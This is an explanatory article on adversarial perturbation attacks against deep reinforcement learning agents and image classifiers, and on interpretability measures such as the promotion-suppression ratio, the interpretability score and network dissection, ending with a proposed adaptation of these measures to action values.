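# Interpretability measures for adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents

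## Reinforcement learning agents, attacks on them, and what an interpretability measure is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, often directly from the pixels of a screen or camera. Anyone who can work out how a network's output depends on its input can often change the output by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers first described these adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and began describing attacks on agents in 2017. Most studies of attacks on agents report how often an attack succeeds or how much it reduces the reward. Interpretability measures describe how an attack works: which parts of the input it exploits, which of the network's outputs it shifts, and which units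 inside the network respond.

### Pong as a decision process

Researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

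Atari's table-tennis game Pong is a simple example. The state is the position and velocity of the ball and the two paddles. The actions are to move the paddle up, move it down or leave it. The agent gets a reward of +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 at every other step. In the common set-up, it receives the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, instead of the state itself. It needs more than one image because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. An attacker can therefore alter the agent's observation without changing the state.

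The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts it to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, so $Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma V(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state. The advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

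As an invented example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and only the current rally counts. The ball is three steps from the agent's edge and above the paddle. Moving up returns it and wins the point 50 steps later, while moving down loses the point in three. Then $Q(s,\text{up})=0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$ and $Q(s,\text{down})=-0.99^{3}\approx -0.97$. If the policy always moves up here, $V(s)$ is also 0.61, the advantage of moving up is zero and that of moving down is −1.58. If the ball is instead at the far side of the screen, the paddle has time to recover from a wrong move, so the three action values are close together.

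A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs an estimate of $Q$ for every action, and the agent plays the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. Other algorithms, such as A3C and TRPO, train a network that outputs action probabilities directly. In both cases the last layer outputs one score per option, much like a classifier's, which is why attacks on classifiers carried over so easily.

### Three ways to compute a perturbation

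An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is an array of numbers that an attacker adds to the input $x$ to change it slightly. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list the usual ways to measure the size of this change: the number of pixels changed ($L_0$), the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single pixel ($L_\infty$). They note that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

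The quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived from a linear model. Take a unit that multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average magnitude $m$ and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon mn$. Each change stays tiny, but the total grows with the number of inputs. A stack of four Pong frames holds 28,224 numbers, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 shifts such a unit as much as driving 28 average pixels from black to white. For a real network the method treats the loss $J$, the training error for label $y$, as linear around the input, and sets

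$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. One gradient computation is enough.

Researchers disagree about whether networks are that linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that inputs and their FGSM counterparts lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the target class's score changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a score whose slope changes slightly many times can still be nearly linear overall. FGSM works in practice either way, but it is safer to treat the linear account as a rough approximation than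 as an explanation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. After each step of size $\alpha$ it recomputes the gradient, and a projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the permitted set $S$ around the original input:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this search 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The final losses were similar, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But the end points were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Two perturbations of the same image can therefore do about equal damage and look nothing alike, so a picture of one shows only one of the network's weak spots.

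Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and maximise the damage; their method fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The function $f$ is zero or less exactly when the network outputs the attacker's chosen class $t$. In their preferred version, $f$ is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of $t$, with negative values set to zero. A binary search finds a suitable constant $c$, and in their experiments each of its 20 rounds took 10,000 gradient steps. This is slow, but the resulting perturbation is easier to interpret than one from FGSM, which in its usual form changes almost every pixel by the same $\epsilon$, so a map of the magnitudes is flat. A minimal $L_2$ perturbation is uneven, with large values where changes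 do the most to produce the chosen outcome.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs as well as, or instead of, clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into the training of a digit classifier, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it remained highly confident in the errors that were left. The learned weights also became more localised and easier to interpret. Mądry and colleagues stated the idea as a min-max problem,

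$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where the inner part is the attack and the outer part trains against it. With PGD as the inner attack they kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For an agent the recipe is the same, with perturbed observations in place of perturbed images.

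### From classifiers to agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) say that their paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, was the first to apply these methods to trained agents; an earlier report by Behzadan and Munir had dealt with interference during training. FGSM needs a label $y$, and a game has no such labels, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's own highest-weighted action, on the stated assumption that the policy plays well. For DQN they first had to convert the action values into probabilities, because the gradient of a hard choice is zero almost everywhere. They attacked policies trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, less than one step of an 8-bit image, cut the return by half or more. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also worked, but less well. The networks were small even for their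 day, with two convolutional layers, and the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the greedy action is still used in place of the true label.

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then sorted the possible attacks, first by the part of the decision process that the attacker alters. An observation attack replaces the observation $s$ with $s+h(s)$, where no entry of $h(s)$ exceeds $\epsilon$, and leaves the real state alone. An action attack changes the action after the network has chosen it, for instance by tampering with the wireless signal to a robot's motors. An attack on the dynamics changes physical properties of the environment or the robot, such as the friction of a road or the mass of the robot's limbs. Xiao and colleagues searched for changes of at most 10% to these properties that would bring the agent to a chosen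 failure state. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a trained search ended at a distance of 0.0017 from that state, compared with 1.89 for random search. In a driving simulator, the trained search was only slightly better than random search, with distances of 22.75 and 25.02.

This division limits what an interpretability measure can describe. A heat map can show where an observation attack perturbed the image. Under an attack on the dynamics, the agent receives genuine frames, so there is no image perturbation to map. The same is true of an adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained to choose moves that make the victim (the attacked agent) fail in a shared game.

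The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients exactly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may or may not be able to query the network. This attacker can train a substitute network and attack that or, with query access, estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down. Estimating the gradient this way takes 14,112 queries for one 84 × 84 image. Xiao and colleagues got similar results with roughly 1,200 to 6,100 queries by sampling pixels near those already found to be sensitive.

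The last distinction applies only to sequences of frames, not to single photographs. An attacker can compute a new perturbation for each frame independently or exploit the similarity between consecutive frames. Xiao and colleagues did the latter by averaging the gradient over some early frames and applying one fixed perturbation to all later frames. Ten frames were enough for a strong attack on Pong. In the driving simulator, the perturbation worked better when they took the gradients from frames where the action values differed most from one another, while random noise under the same bound was ineffective. They also noted which attacks run in real time, and judged the Carlini–Wagner method too slow to run frame by frame. Ilahi and colleagues' survey instead groups attacks by state, action, reward and model, which includes attacks that corrupt the rewards during training.

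### What an interpretability measure adds

Huang and colleagues show two attacks on the same Pong policy. The first is an FGSM perturbation under an $L_\infty$ bound, spread so thinly over the screen that it disappears when the image is stored in 8 bits. The second has the same total budget but can concentrate it on a few pixels, and it draws a fake ball below the real one. In both cases the paddle misses and the agent loses the point. The two attacks have equal success rates and comparable sizes, but only the second has a visible explanation that anyone can follow, which is that the policy is now chasing the wrong ball.

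An interpretability measure of an attack is a number or a map that captures such a difference. It may show where the perturbation falls relative to the important parts of the image, how it changes each of the network's outputs, or which internal units change their activity. Work on image classifiers has produced several such numbers. The promotion-suppression ratio compares how much a perturbation raises the output for the wrong class with how much it lowers the output for the right one. The interpretability score is the share of the perturbation that falls on regions marked as important by a saliency map (a heat map of what matters to the output).

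There is much less work to draw on for agents. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2025 survey of attacks and defences published since 2021, Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that research has concentrated on robustness, with "comparatively little attention paid to interpretability and trustworthiness". This is their judgement rather than a count of papers. They also think evaluation focuses too often on performance metrics.

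Part of the reason may be that measures designed for classifiers do not transfer to agents unchanged. When a classifier labels a cat as a dog, the error is immediate and can be checked against the true label, but whether an agent's action is wrong depends on what happens afterwards. In the Pong example above, an attack that flips "up" to "down" loses the rally when the ball is three steps away and does almost no harm when it is across the screen, though the change in the network's output may look identical. As Wu and colleagues point out, the effect of an attack may also take several steps to show. And once the agent has acted on a false observation, the game unfolds differently, so later frames no longer have a clean counterpart for comparison.

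A changed action is not always harmful. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hussenot and colleagues on the game Space Invaders, in which perturbations computed for each frame forced a DQN agent to follow a different policy. The agent's score rose substantially, to near the average of Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. If the attack were scored like an attack on a classifier, with the agent's own greedy action as the true label, each changed action would count as an error.

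## How attacks on image classifiers are measured

Image classification has true labels, which agents lack, and a targeted attack also has a chosen wrong label. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses both labels to separate two ways an attack can work, by removing evidence for the true label and by adding evidence for the wrong one. It measures how each part of a perturbation changes the classifier's scores, where in the image the perturbation falls, and which network units respond to it.

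### Promotion and suppression

The scores are logits, the raw numbers a classifier computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. Let $Z(x)_c$ be the logit of class $c$ for input $x$. An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the clean image $x_0$ and produces $x'=x_0+\delta$, which the network assigns to the target label $t$ instead of the true label $t_0$.

Xu and colleagues divide the image into squares of 13 × 13 pixels, which makes 529 squares for an image of 299 × 299. They take the adversarial image, remove the perturbation from one square, leave it in place everywhere else, and run the network again. This gives two changes for square $i$:

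$$d_{0,i}=\max\{Z(x'-\delta_i)_{t_0}-Z(x')_{t_0},\ \xi\}$$

$$d_{t,i}=\max\{Z(x')_t-Z(x'-\delta_i)_t,\ \xi\}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the part of the perturbation inside the square. The change $d_{0,i}$ is how far the true label's score recovers once that part is gone, so it measures suppression. The change $d_{t,i}$ is how far the target's score falls, so it measures promotion. The constant $\xi$ is a small positive number that replaces zero and negative changes. The sensitivity score of the square is the sum $s_i=d_{0,i}+d_{t,i}$, and its promotion-suppression ratio (PSR) is

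$$r_i=\log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}.$$

Because of the logarithm, a square that promotes twice as much as it suppresses has a PSR of +1, and one that suppresses twice as much as it promotes has a PSR of −1. Xu and colleagues use these values as cut-offs, calling a square promotion-dominated above +1, suppression-dominated below −1 and balanced in between.

Suppose removing the perturbation from one square raises the true label's score from 2.0 to 3.5 and lowers the target's score from 5.0 to 4.5. Then $d_0$ is 1.5, $d_t$ is 0.5, and the sensitivity score is 2.0. The PSR is $\log_2(0.5/1.5)\approx -1.58$, so the square is suppression-dominated, meaning its perturbation works mainly by lowering the true label's score. If the target's score had fallen to 4.0, the PSR would be −0.58 and the square would count as balanced.

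The PSR does not measure the size of a square's effect. A square that suppresses by 0.15 and promotes by 0.05 has the same PSR as the one above, with a tenth of the effect. A square with no effect gets $\xi$ for both changes, so its PSR is 0 and it counts as balanced. The choice of $\xi$ also determines the extreme values. If a square promotes the target by 0.5 and does not suppress the true label, its PSR is 5.6 when $\xi$ is 0.01 and 12.3 when $\xi$ is 0.0001. In such cases, only the category is meaningful, not the magnitude. Xu and colleagues' PSR maps show only the 70% of perturbed squares with the highest sensitivity scores, which should exclude most of the ineffective ones.

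Removing one square at a time takes the rest of the perturbation into account, unlike a pixel-by-pixel gradient. But if two squares each contain enough of a fake object to cause the misclassification, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores even though removing both would stop the attack.

The experiments used 5,000 adversarial examples from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with two networks (ResNet-101 and Inception-v3) and four attacks: IFGSM, Carlini–Wagner, EAD and StrAttack. IFGSM is an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method. EAD extends the Carlini–Wagner objective with a penalty that sets many of the changes to zero, and StrAttack confines the changes to a limited number of patches. For Carlini–Wagner, EAD and StrAttack, the squares with the largest perturbations tended to have the highest sensitivity scores, and the correlation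 was strongest for StrAttack. It was weaker for IFGSM, partly because that attack's perturbation is nearly uniform and so varies little between squares.

Xu and colleagues also show single images, which are easier to grasp than the correlations. When the Carlini–Wagner attack made the network classify a photograph of a Japanese spaniel as "bullfrog", the suppression-dominated squares lay on the dog's face, and the promotion-dominated ones lay where the network now detected a frog's face. When they attacked the same photograph with "acoustic guitar" and "desktop computer" as targets, the positions of the promotion-dominated squares changed with the target.

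### Class activation maps and the interpretability score

To explain why an attack uses particular squares, Xu and colleagues compared the perturbation with a class activation map (CAM). This is a saliency map for one chosen class, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced. Each unit in a network's last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers $f_k(u,v)$ that are high where the unit's preferred pattern appears in the image. In a suitable network, the next step pools each grid into a single number by adding up its cells, and the class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Since both steps are sums, their order can be swapped:

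$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{u,v}f_k(u,v)=\sum_{u,v}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c f_k(u,v)}_{M_c(u,v)}$$

The weight $w_k^c$ is the importance of unit $k$ for class $c$, and $M_c$ is the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero, so the map's cells add up to the class score and each cell is the contribution of one location. In their photograph of a dome, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

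The method works directly only on networks with this pooling step. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from older networks such as AlexNet and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The maps are also coarse, and enlarging them to the size of the image does not add detail. The last grid of GoogLeNet, one of the networks they used, has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

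An attack yields four maps, because the clean and adversarial images each have one for the true label and one for the target label. In one example, an attack changed the classification from "badger" to "computer". The region that had supported "badger" faded, and the region for "computer" grew stronger. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) starts from this double change, though other researchers have built attacks that leave the map of the predicted class intact.

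The interpretability score (IS) turns the comparison between perturbation and map into a number. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, introduced it a year before the PSR. It starts from a mask $B$ that is 1 wherever the map reaches a threshold $\nu$ and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta)=\frac{\lVert B\circ\delta\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $B\circ\delta$ is the part of the perturbation inside the marked region. In 2019, Xu and colleagues set $\nu$ at the 70% quantile of the map, so the mask covers the top 30% of pixels. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the region and 0 if none of it does.

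Scores in between are easy to misread. Take a perturbation that changes all $n$ pixels by the same amount $e$. Its length is $e\sqrt{n}$, and the part inside the mask has length $e\sqrt{0.3n}$, so

$$\mathrm{IS}=\frac{e\sqrt{0.3n}}{e\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{0.3}\approx 0.55.$$

This perturbation does not depend on the image, yet it scores more than half. Changes scattered at random score about the same on average. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the map gives no information about where the perturbation lies, and a lower score means that the attack changes the marked region less than the rest of the image. This baseline is the square root of the share of pixels in the mask, so it varies with the threshold, from 0.32 for the top 10% of pixels to 0.84 for the top 70%.

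Using class activation maps, the 2018 study found an average IS of 0.65 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.77 for StrAttack over 500 ImageNet examples. Squaring the scores makes them easier to compare, because the squared scores inside and outside the mask add up to 1. The mask contained 42% of the squared length of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations and 59% of StrAttack's. If the mask covered 30% of the pixels there too, a uniform perturbation would have had 30% of its squared length inside it. The Carlini–Wagner attack favours the masked region, but much less than a score of 0.65 might suggest.

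The larger 2019 experiment compared all four attacks on ResNet-101, using the true label's map on the clean image and the target's map on the adversarial one. StrAttack had the highest scores and IFGSM the lowest. IFGSM's low scores are unsurprising, since a nearly uniform perturbation will score close to the baseline on any map. Replacing CAM with two other mapping methods, GradCAM++ and RISE, made little difference, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the large overlap between the masks.

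An attack can score well below 1 even if all of its changes fall within the regions for the true label and the target. If these regions do not overlap and the attack divides its squared length equally between them, it scores $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ on each map. Where the regions overlap, one change can suppress the true label and promote the target at the same time. Xu and colleagues found that most squares in such images were balanced.

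### Attacks confined to part of the image

StrAttack, the subject of the 2018 paper, is an attempt to find out which patches of an image an attack needs. It takes the Carlini–Wagner objective and adds a penalty on the perturbation's length in each square, summed over all squares:

$$g(\delta)=\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2$$

A perturbation of length 5 has a penalty of 5 if it all lies in one square. If it has length 3 in one square and 4 in another, its total length is still 5, but the penalty is 7. For the same total length, the penalty is therefore lower when the perturbation is concentrated in a few squares than when it is spread lightly over many. At each iteration, the algorithm shrinks the perturbation in every square and sets it to zero where its length is below a cut-off.

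On ImageNet, with target labels drawn at random, StrAttack changed 52,328 of an image's roughly 268,000 colour values on average, while the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 263,140. But StrAttack's perturbations had a larger average $L_2$ length (1.06 versus 0.68) and a larger maximum change to any value (0.075 versus 0.03).

The many tiny changes in a Carlini–Wagner perturbation are not just noise. When Xu and colleagues cut these perturbations down to the number of changes that StrAttack makes, only 6.7% of them still fooled the network. The 2019 study nevertheless found that an attack can do without most of its changes if it may recompute the others. For this test, Xu and colleagues ranked the squares by sensitivity score, discarded the lowest-ranked ones until these accounted for 30% of the total score, and ran the attack again on what remained. The results for ResNet-101 were:

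| Attack | Colour values changed, before → after | $L_2$ length, before → after | Largest change, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 → 61,055 | 2.63 → 1.87 | 0.017 → 0.035 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 → 21,103 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.028 → 0.029 |
| EAD | 66,584 → 20,147 | 1.52 → 1.23 | 0.234 → 0.096 |
| StrAttack | 30,823 → 18,744 | 1.25 → 1.13 | 0.105 → 0.087 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on every image with only 8% of its changes, though its perturbation was about 4% longer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the discarded changes were redundant and that removing them does not make the perturbation stronger. The second claim is slightly too strong for IFGSM, whose largest change doubled. The discarded changes were also redundant only in a limited sense, since the 6.7% figure shows that the small changes mattered until the attack could compensate for their loss.

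Xu and colleagues also tried confining StrAttack to the region that CAM marks for the true label, so that it could alter only the part of the image that supports the right answer, but this worked badly. In their example, an attack that makes the classifier label a flatworm as "knot", the largest distortion in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. A shortage of pixels is probably not the reason, because the mask leaves about 30% of the image open and StrAttack needed only 7% of the colour values when it could choose them by sensitivity score. Their explanation is that the attack also has to promote "knot", and the region for that lies elsewhere. One image is weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation fits the spaniel, where the promotion-dominated squares moved with the target.

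The first version of the IS used an adversarial saliency map instead of CAM. Papernot and colleagues had devised these maps in 2016 to choose which pixels to attack. In the simplified form that Xu and colleagues used, the map's value for colour value $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\frac{\partial Z(x)_{t_0}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if increasing $x_i$ slightly raises the target's score and lowers the true label's, and zero otherwise. The map is a forecast from the clean image that treats each value separately, whereas the PSR measures what a finished perturbation does. It also leaves out every value that would help the attack by decreasing. Real perturbations go in both directions, so part of an effective one will fall outside the map by definition. StrAttack scored higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack on this version too, but Xu and colleagues concede that the improvement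 looks small.

StrAttack is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2025, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, presented ATOS, which comes closer to counting perturbed patches directly. It covers the image with overlapping windows and penalises

$$\sum_b\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta_b\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right),$$

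where $\delta_b$ is the perturbation inside window $b$. An untouched window adds nothing, and a window whose perturbation is large compared with $\sigma$ adds almost 1. The algorithm starts with a large $\sigma$, which makes the function smooth and easy to minimise, and reduces it in steps until the sum nearly equals the number of perturbed windows. Because the windows overlap, a patch can form at almost any position and in many shapes.

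Heshmati and colleagues tested ATOS on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one hard setting, the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. On ResNet-152 in that setting, ATOS changed 3,455 pixels on average and always succeeded, while StrAttack changed 22,894 and succeeded on 97.9% of images. ATOS also had the smaller maximum change. In a version without a limit on the size of the changes, however, a rival attack called GSE altered fewer pixels than ATOS on a vision transformer (2,325 against 2,644), though it spread them over almost twice as many windows.

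ATOS had a higher IS than StrAttack on all the standard networks in the study. Heshmati and colleagues computed IS from adversarial saliency maps, so their values are not comparable with the CAM-based ones above. This version of IS is also somewhat circular, because the map and the attack both rely on gradients of the network's output scores. A high IS then shows that the attack changes input values the network is sensitive to, which is roughly what any good gradient attack should do.

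On two networks with strong defences against attacks, the ATOS perturbations became visible and began to resemble the target class. Heshmati and colleagues interpret them as counterfactual explanations, which are small, meaningful changes to an image that would change the network's answer. With "snail" as the target, the two networks required different changes, which may reflect differences in what each has learned about snails. There are few examples, and the changes were judged meaningful by eye.

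IS values would also be hard to compare between defended and ordinary networks. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), adversarial training has a side effect similar to an $L_1$ penalty on the network's gradients, which makes gradient-based saliency maps sparse. If IS is computed from these maps, the same perturbation can produce different values for two networks because their maps differ.

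### Units that respond to an attack

Scores and maps leave open what happens in the layers between. For this, Xu and colleagues turned to network dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed to match single units with concepts that people can name. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection. The places in image $x$ where it exceeds that level, enlarged to the size of the image, form the unit's active region $M_k(x)$. They compare this with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label for concept $c$:

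$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c)=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Intersection over union is the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. Two equally large regions with an overlap of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the choice as unexplained and points out that few units reach it even in the most interpretable network. On the first point, Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they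 accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels are thus fairly reliable in deep layers but not in early ones.

To measure how an attack affects a unit, Xu and colleagues ran an untargeted PGD attack on the Broden images, with ResNet-152 as the network, and compared each unit's active region before and after:

$$v(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M_k(x)-M_k(x')\rVert_2\big]$$

Every entry of $M_k$ is 0 or 1, so the norm is the square root of the number of pixels that join or leave the active region. If a unit stops activating on 100 pixels of a lamp and starts activating on 100 pixels of a sofa, the norm is $\sqrt{200}\approx 14$. Xu and colleagues give the activation threshold as the top 5% instead of the top 0.5%, which is either a looser setting or a misprint.

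They then tested whether the units most sensitive to the attack are also the most interpretable. They added up the interpretability of the $N$ most sensitive units in a layer and compared the sum with the sums for $N$ units picked at random. The p-value is the probability that a random set has a sum at least as high. They repeated this for $N$ from 10 to 100 in four layers, and most p-values were below 0.05. The link was stronger in the two deeper layers than in the two shallower ones. Among the 100 most sensitive units, detectors of objects and parts appeared mainly in the deeper layers, while colour and texture detectors were the most common in the shallower ones.

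The link became more significant as $N$ grew, but larger samples make any real difference easier to detect, so this does not show that the link itself is stronger. A more serious weakness is that Xu and colleagues define a unit's interpretability as its average overlap with all concepts, which can reward vague units over specific ones. Bau and colleagues tested each unit on 1,197 concepts. With that many concepts, a unit with an overlap of 0.30 with "lamp" and none with anything else would average 0.00025, while a unit with a meaningless overlap of 0.001 with every concept would average 0.001, four times as much. The counts of detectors do not have this problem.

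Single images show more clearly what the attack does to these units. When Xu and colleagues made a classifier label a table lamp as a "studio couch", a unit that detects the colour orange responded less in an early layer. In the last layer, lamp detectors responded less and sofa detectors responded more. An attack from "airliner" to "seashore" likewise weakened the response of airplane detectors and strengthened that of beach detectors, but a detector for blue hardly changed, presumably because both sky and sea are blue. The PSR measures the same two effects, suppression of the true label and promotion of the target, but here they appear in units labelled with the concepts they detect.

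None of this establishes that the attack works through those units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises the same objection to dissection generally, since a unit's overlap with a concept does not show what the unit does in the network. Xu and colleagues partly tested this in a small masking experiment. They switched off ten units in the last convolutional layer that were both sensitive and interpretable, and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD. Accuracy under a 10-step attack was 60.1%, compared with 41.7% for the intact network and 40.5% with ten random units switched off. Masking the ten chosen units lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.2% to 75.9%. With 100 attack steps, accuracy was 33.6% with the mask and 15.7% without it, so masking weakens the attack but does not stop it. The ten units clearly matter to the attack, but it is less clear that the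 concepts do, because Xu and colleagues did not also mask ten equally sensitive units that matched no concept.

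## Replacing class scores with action values and return

The simplest way to apply the promotion-suppression ratio (PSR) and the interpretability score (IS) to agents is to keep the formulas of Xu and colleagues and replace class scores with action values and return. No published study appears to have done this with either measure, and the definitions below have not yet been tested on a trained agent.

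### Action values in place of class scores

Let $s$ be the true observation at one step of an attacked game, and $s'=s+\delta$ what the agent receives. The greedy action on the true observation, $a^*$, takes the place of the true label. The action the agent picks under attack, $a'$, takes the place of the target. With $Q$ for the network's action-value estimates, the two changes for square $i$ become

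$$d_{0,i}=\max\{Q(s'-\delta_i,a^*)-Q(s',a^*),\ \xi\}$$

$$d_{t,i}=\max\{Q(s',a')-Q(s'-\delta_i,a'),\ \xi\}$$

and the PSR is still $\log_2(d_{t,i}/d_{0,i})$. The small constant $\xi$ again replaces zero and negative changes.

These formulas use only the current observation, with and without its perturbation, so they still work after the attack has changed the course of the game. Earlier perturbations are harder to remove. If the agent sees the last four frames, an analyst has to decide whether to clean a square in the newest frame or in all four. Agents with a memory don't allow this choice, because they carry an internal state from step to step, and traces of old perturbations can survive in it when the current frame is clean. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four such agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment, on 20 simulated control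 tasks.

The IS needs less adjustment because only the saliency map used to make its mask has to change. The map must mark the parts of the input that matter to an action instead of a class.

The PSR, however, is misleading when a perturbation shifts the values of both actions equally. Suppose an agent would normally go left and an attack makes it go right. Under attack, $Q(\text{left})=10$ and $Q(\text{right})=11$. With the perturbation removed from one square, the values are 12 and 13. Left's value recovers by 2, so $d_0=2$. Right's value rises instead of falling, so $d_t=\xi$. If $\xi$ is 0.01, the PSR is $\log_2(0.005)\approx-7.6$, which makes the square strongly suppression-dominated. But the perturbation in that square lowers both values by 2, so right leads by 1 with or without it, and the agent's preference doesn't change. If the perturbation raised both values by 2, the PSR would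 be about +7.6, which is equally misleading.

Adding a constant to all of a classifier's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, but the overall level of an agent's action values reflects how good the situation looks. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) describes saliency maps for agents as particularly challenging to evaluate, partly because the outputs of a value-based agent encode both the value of the current state and the value of each action in it.

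Training makes the problem worse. A classifier is trained to push the correct logit above the others. According to *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a DQN agent is not trained to separate its action values in this way, because its training minimises the Bellman error, the mismatch between an action value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The action values can therefore lie close together while rising or falling a long way together, so these common shifts may well be larger than the differences that decide the action.

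The IS has the same flaw because it depends on a map. A map computed for $Q(s,a^*)$ will mark anything that affects the value of the state, such as a display of remaining lives, so a perturbation of that display could score highly without favouring any action over another.

### Removing the common shift

The obvious repair is to replace action values with advantages, which subtract the value of the state. For a greedy policy, the state's value is its highest action value. In the example above, left then has an advantage of −1 and right an advantage of 0, with or without the square. Neither advantage changes, so the PSR is 0 and the sensitivity score is only $2\xi$. Log-probabilities give the same result, because a softmax depends only on differences between its inputs.

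Both repairs remove the common shift. They do not agree, however, on what counts as promotion. Suppose a square raises $Q(\text{right})$ from 11 to 13 and leaves $Q(\text{left})$ at 10. With $\xi=0.01$ the possible readings are:

| Scores used | Suppression of left | Promotion of right | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 0.01 | 2 | +7.6 |
| Advantage over the highest value | 2 | 0.01 | −7.6 |
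| Advantage over the average value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probabilities (softmax of the values) | 1.74 | 0.26 | −2.7 |

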